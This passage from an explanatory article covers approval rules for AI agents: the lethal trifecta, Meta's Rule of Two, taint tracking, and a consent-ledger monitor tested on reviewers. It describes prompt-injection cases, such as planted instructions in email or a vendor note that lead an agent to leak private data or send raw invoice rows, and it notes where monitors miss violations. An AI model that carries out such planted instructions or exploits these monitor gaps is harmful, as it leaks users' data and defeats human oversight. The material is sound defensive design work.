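The last condition requires judging severity separately. If the office assistant replaces a supplier's bank details, anyone with the old record can restore them in seconds. But if the company pays an invoice in the meantime, the money may go to a thief, so the edit should need approval even though it is easy to reverse. An email telling a supplier that the office closes at five can't be undone, but a mistake in it would usually do little harm.

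Testing also matters because people may trust a recovery feature before they have used it. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) showed 37 people the same recorded agent behaviour through two interfaces. One was an ordinary chat, and the other displayed the task's current state and marked each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. People reported more trust and more control over recovery with the second interface. The interfaces differed in several ways, so the labels may not explain the whole effect. Still, a "reversible" label on an untested tool could give users unjustified confidence that its effects can be undone.

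For the office assistant, a tested trash folder could remove the two daily prompts for folder deletions if nobody urgently needs the folders, reducing the day's total from 40 prompts to 38. The host could also hold the 20 emails in an outbox and ask the user to review them in two batches, which would bring the total to 20. The user would still need to read all 20 emails, and might check the last few in a batch less carefully. The four payments would keep their individual prompts.

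## Combinations of tools that are dangerous together

Approval rules that judge each tool separately can miss harm that requires several tools. For example, searching a mailbox changes nothing and emailing a supplier may look routine, but an agent that does both can send private messages outside the company. In 2009, William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel addressed the same problem on Android with a program called Kirin. At installation, Kirin checked the permissions an app requested and rejected the app if they matched any of nine rules, most of which described combinations of permissions.

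One rule rejected apps that could detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet, since such an app could upload recordings of the owner's calls. Another rejected apps that could read the phone's precise location, launch whenever the phone started, and use the internet, because they could track the owner. Both rules apply only to apps with internet access, which Android now grants automatically.

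Enck and colleagues tried the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in Google's store. The rules flagged ten apps. Five had functions the researchers considered dangerous, and the other five had permissions that were reasonable for what the apps did. Half of the alarms were false, but false alarms affected fewer than 2% of the apps tested. The test doesn't show how many harmful apps passed.

With an agent, the attacker doesn't have to write the software. It can be enough to write something the agent will read.

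### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker puts instructions to collect and send the data in content the agent reads, and language models can't reliably distinguish these instructions from the user's. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft.

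One tool can supply more than one part of a dangerous combination. A mailbox holds private data, and anyone can add untrusted content to it by sending an email. Data can also leave by less obvious routes than email, such as a request for a web page or image, or a link the user clicks.

Willison lists 17 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers had found this weakness by June 2025. The vendors fixed most of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do this for users who combine tools themselves, because no vendor controls the whole set.

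Checking servers one at a time wouldn't solve the problem either. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found 121 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers with tools that bring in outside content, 149 with tools that reach private data and 89 with tools that can send data over a network, but only two with all three. The MCP maintainers treat the risk as a property of the session because users routinely combine several servers in one session. They also warn that an agent with an unrestricted shell needs only one planted instruction to leak data.

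### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft, but planted instructions can also make an agent delete files or pay a thief. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, widens the idea. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
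- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context or be supervised by a person's approval or another reliable check. The name echoes a guideline that Willison describes in *Chromium Docs* (2025). Since 2019, Chromium browser programmers have had to avoid combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privileges.

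Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents, each of which gives up a different property.

| Agent | What it keeps | What it gives up | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | C | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit addresses it has composed itself |
| Web researcher | A and C | B | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's saved logins |
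| Internal coding agent | B and C | A | A filter admits only material from trusted authors |

The web researcher and the coding agent can work without supervision under this rule. An agent can also change capabilities during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining that access.

The rule lets the coding agent change production systems without asking anyone, so other safeguards have to prevent harmful changes. No attacker directed the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, so a rule against prompt injection would not have addressed the cause. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges and should supplement limits on access.

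#### Objections and replies

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of changing state and called the rule the best practical advice available. He soon added the objection that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe", although an agent can do harm with those two properties alone. He repeated this objection in an online discussion (simonw, 2025).

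One of the rule's authors replied that B covers any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data. An agent without B can therefore change things only where the changes don't matter much, such as in a sandbox. The author still accepted that "safe" was wrong, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". He described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst results of prompt injection. The reply answers the logical objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on developers recognising every system that matters.

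Another commenter argued that most people want agents with all three properties, and that the person supervising such an agent would end up approving everything. Meta concedes much of this in its post, noting that some users confirm warnings blindly and that human approval is disruptive or ineffective for some background tasks. Meta still prefers human approval and conventional software controls for now, and is researching agents that could supervise other agents.

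Deciding which inputs are trustworthy can also be hard. One participant in the discussion said that a company's own customer database is untrustworthy if outsiders can add to it through a form. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. If an agent saves notes for later sessions, text planted in them could outlast the session that Meta's rule governs.

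A filter that recognises planted instructions may not be a reliable substitute for these restrictions. Willison reports on a study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them had found almost no successful attacks. Some models have improved since then. In the Trajectory Labs test described earlier, attacks almost never succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, even without permission checks, but they succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that doesn't depend on the model is still useful when the host can't be sure which models resist attacks.

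### Which of the office assistant's tools to restrict

The office assistant from the first section has all three of Willison's capabilities and all three of Meta's properties.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Can send data out | Changes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Edit record | If it returns the record | If outsiders can add to records | No | Yes |
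| Send mail | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay invoice | No | No | A little, in the payment reference | Yes |
| Delete folder | No | No | No | Yes |
| Run shell command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The shell should be removed first, since it supplies every capability by itself and, as an earlier section showed, narrow tools can do most of its work. Without the shell, the mail search still provides private data and untrusted content. Sending mail would complete the trifecta, so it needs a check. If the payment tool accepts a free-text reference, it also needs either a check or a fixed reference format. These checks produce 20 to 24 prompts a day, all of which the tiered design already included.

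The Rule of Two requires more approvals because planted text could make the assistant change a supplier's bank details or delete a folder. As long as the assistant searches mail from strangers, someone has to check its 40 edits and two deletions as well as the 20 emails and four payments. That makes 66 prompts, compared with 26 in the tiered design without the shell.

The company could instead limit the mail search to messages from colleagues, which removes property A if colleagues don't forward text from outsiders. The rule would then let the assistant make the edits without asking for approval. It would still ask before payments and deletions, since it can make mistakes without an attacker's help. But the assistant may not be useful enough if it can't read customers' emails.

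Separate sessions are more practical. One could search mail and prepare a list of corrections, and another could edit records without access to the mailbox. A person would have to check the list before the second session used it, because it may contain whatever an attacker planted in the mail.

### Checking tools at the start or tracking what the agent reads

A host can enforce either rule by checking the set of tools before the session starts, as Kirin checked permissions before installation. If the set breaks the rule, the host removes a tool or requires approval to use it. Nothing the agent reads later can change the result. However, the check depends on knowing which tools reach private data, which bring in untrusted content and which can send data out. MCP has no label for private data, though the proposed sensitivity annotations would help.

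The check also restricts sessions that never use the dangerous combination. If the office assistant spends a morning correcting phone numbers from a list the user typed, it has to ask about every correction just because the mail tool is available.

The other approach is to track what the agent has read and tighten approval afterwards. Security researchers call material from a source of concern "tainted", and anything derived from it is tainted too. TaintDroid (Enck, 2010) took this approach on phones, tracking private data as apps used it. *AOHP* (2026) describes an Android-based system for agents that does something similar and checks private data before the agent displays, stores, submits or transmits it.

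FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Before a tool call runs, FIDES can apply two rules:

1. A consequential call may run only if the choice of tool and all of its arguments come from trusted material.
2. Data may go to a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is allowed to read the data.

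When an agent combines data from several sources, the result may go only to people who are allowed to read all of them. If Anna and Ben may read a salary list, and Ben and Carla may read a budget, a message that draws on both may go only to Ben. This rule limits where the data can go, but planted text can still influence a call. Requiring calls to depend only on trusted material prevents that influence, but it still allows a user to deliberately send private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

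#### How far taint should spread

The simplest tracking method marks the whole session as tainted once the agent has read anything untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes this method as free of false negatives but unusable, because one web excerpt taints everything in the session's memory. It proposes labeling each remembered item by the sources that support it, so a clean customer list stays clean even if the agent has also read a stranger's email. An attacker can exploit this labeling by writing content that makes it hard to tell which source an item came from.

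Tracing content's influence through a language model is harder than tracking a file. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 400 scenarios, in half of which an attacker's content reaches or influences a consequential call. The content may reappear word for word, or only its meaning may remain after several steps. It may determine which action the agent takes without appearing in the call, or return in a later session. A tracker that compares text would catch the verbatim copies but could miss the rest.

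| Method | What it blocks or asks about needlessly | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the tools at the start | Sessions that have the dangerous tools but don't combine them | Tools with wrong labels, tools added later, and planted text saved by an earlier session |
| Tracking the whole session | Unrelated calls made after the agent has read something untrusted | Sources with wrong labels, and saved text that has lost its label |
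| Tracking each item | Calls that use untrusted but harmless material | Influence that the tracker attributes to the wrong source or doesn't notice |

With session tracking, the order of work affects the number of prompts. If the office assistant makes 30 of its 40 edits in a new session before reading any mail, the day's total under the Rule of Two falls from 66 prompts to 36. The total stays at 66 if the assistant searches the mailbox first and never starts a new session.

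If taint only accumulates, an agent can become unable to finish its work. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by letting the agent examine untrusted data in a confined side task, so the data doesn't enter the main context. Another option is to track only a call's sensitive arguments. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes one system that checks whether untrusted sources have influenced those arguments. For a payment, they would presumably include the payee's account.

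Some evidence suggests that tracking what an agent has read is worthwhile. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, this tracking was why their gate caught more attack actions than asking before every write, with almost no extra prompts.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose measuring such systems by the share of consequential actions an agent can carry out securely without a person's approval. They note that information-flow defences tend to reduce the number of completed tasks and use more computing. Their own agent, which considers the security policy when planning its steps, needed less human approval on two prompt-injection benchmarks without completing fewer tasks.

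### The auditor who should receive only totals

Tracking can also change what a person sees before approving a call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to email `report.csv` to the auditor.

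The email tool is permitted, the recipient is approved, and the filename is unremarkable, so a reviewer would see nothing wrong even if the prompt showed the full address and the attachment's name. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the email to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending the file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the call itself.

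#### A record of where the file came from

The Cumulative Consent Ledger records the calls an agent makes, with their arguments and effects, and does not use the agent's own description of them. It uses these records to build a graph showing which data each file came from, where the agent copied it, and who gained access to it.

When the agent writes a new file, the ledger assumes that every input contributed to it. If L(x) stands for everything that x came from, and the agent wrote `report.csv` from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then:

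L(`report.csv`) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The file's recorded ancestry includes the ancestry of all its inputs. This can overstate the file's connection to a source, since the agent may have read an input without using it, but it keeps sensitive sources in the record.

A file's ancestry alone can't settle the auditor's case, because correct totals also come from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to compare the user's restriction with how the agent produced the file. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

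#### What the reviewer sees

The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction word for word. Below it are the file's history and the exact pending call, including the tool, file and recipient. Above the buttons is a summary of both: the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows", and the email would send it to the approved auditor. The reviewer can open the highlighted events that support this summary. The screen doesn't label the email a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

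Hossain and colleagues tested this screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about requests that broke the user's restriction. The chronological log contained the same facts as the ledger, so the interfaces in the last two rows of the table differ only in how they organise the evidence.

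| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and chronological log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

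Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. After adjustment for differences such as task and workflow length, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, but people decided about five seconds faster with it.

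The ledger did not seem to help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

The ledger provides better evidence than the short description but takes longer to read. At the median time per prompt, the 40 daily prompts in the original tiered design would take about 22 minutes with the ledger, compared with 11 minutes with the short description. A company might reserve the ledger for calls whose history matters, such as emails with attachments.

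#### How well the monitor finds violations

The volunteers saw correct statements, but a working system has to generate the statements itself. In a separate test with 120 scripted violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 95.0% of the local violations and 86.2% of the cumulative ones. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases.

The monitor found 69 of the 80 cumulative violations when it had both the record of earlier steps and the user's restriction. It found only 16 without the record and 30 without the restriction, and removing the restriction also tripled its false alarms to 15. Generic warnings about sensitive calls would therefore be a poor substitute for checking what the user had forbidden.

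Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block calls without asking anyone. They used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, as agents. With blocking on, unauthorised effects occurred in six of 120 runs with planted instructions for the Llama agent, down from 52, and in seven for the Qwen agent, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Stronger models might attempt fewer forbidden actions, leaving the monitor less to prevent.

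These results depend on a complete record. When part of it was missing, the monitor found 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Gaps are likely in practice, because a remote server may not report everything it does with a file.

#### Risks of summarising consequences

If the ledger's summary shows the wrong origin for a file with no sign of doubt, a reviewer may trust it without opening the events behind it. Hossain and colleagues therefore regard links to those events as essential, and they also want the screen to mark gaps in the record. They did not test whether people notice when a summary is false or incomplete.

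Reviewers approved 103 of 120 harmless requests with the ledger and 105 with the log, so the summary may also make people too cautious, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave the volunteers reason to stay alert. In an office where almost every request is harmless, people might start to skim the summary as they skim other prompts.

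Hossain and colleagues suggest reducing that burden by having the monitor block clear violations and send a question to a person only when it lacks evidence, with the screen showing what evidence is missing. In the main test, this would have produced eight questions across 240 cases. A less complete record would lead to more questions and leave the person with less evidence for answering them.
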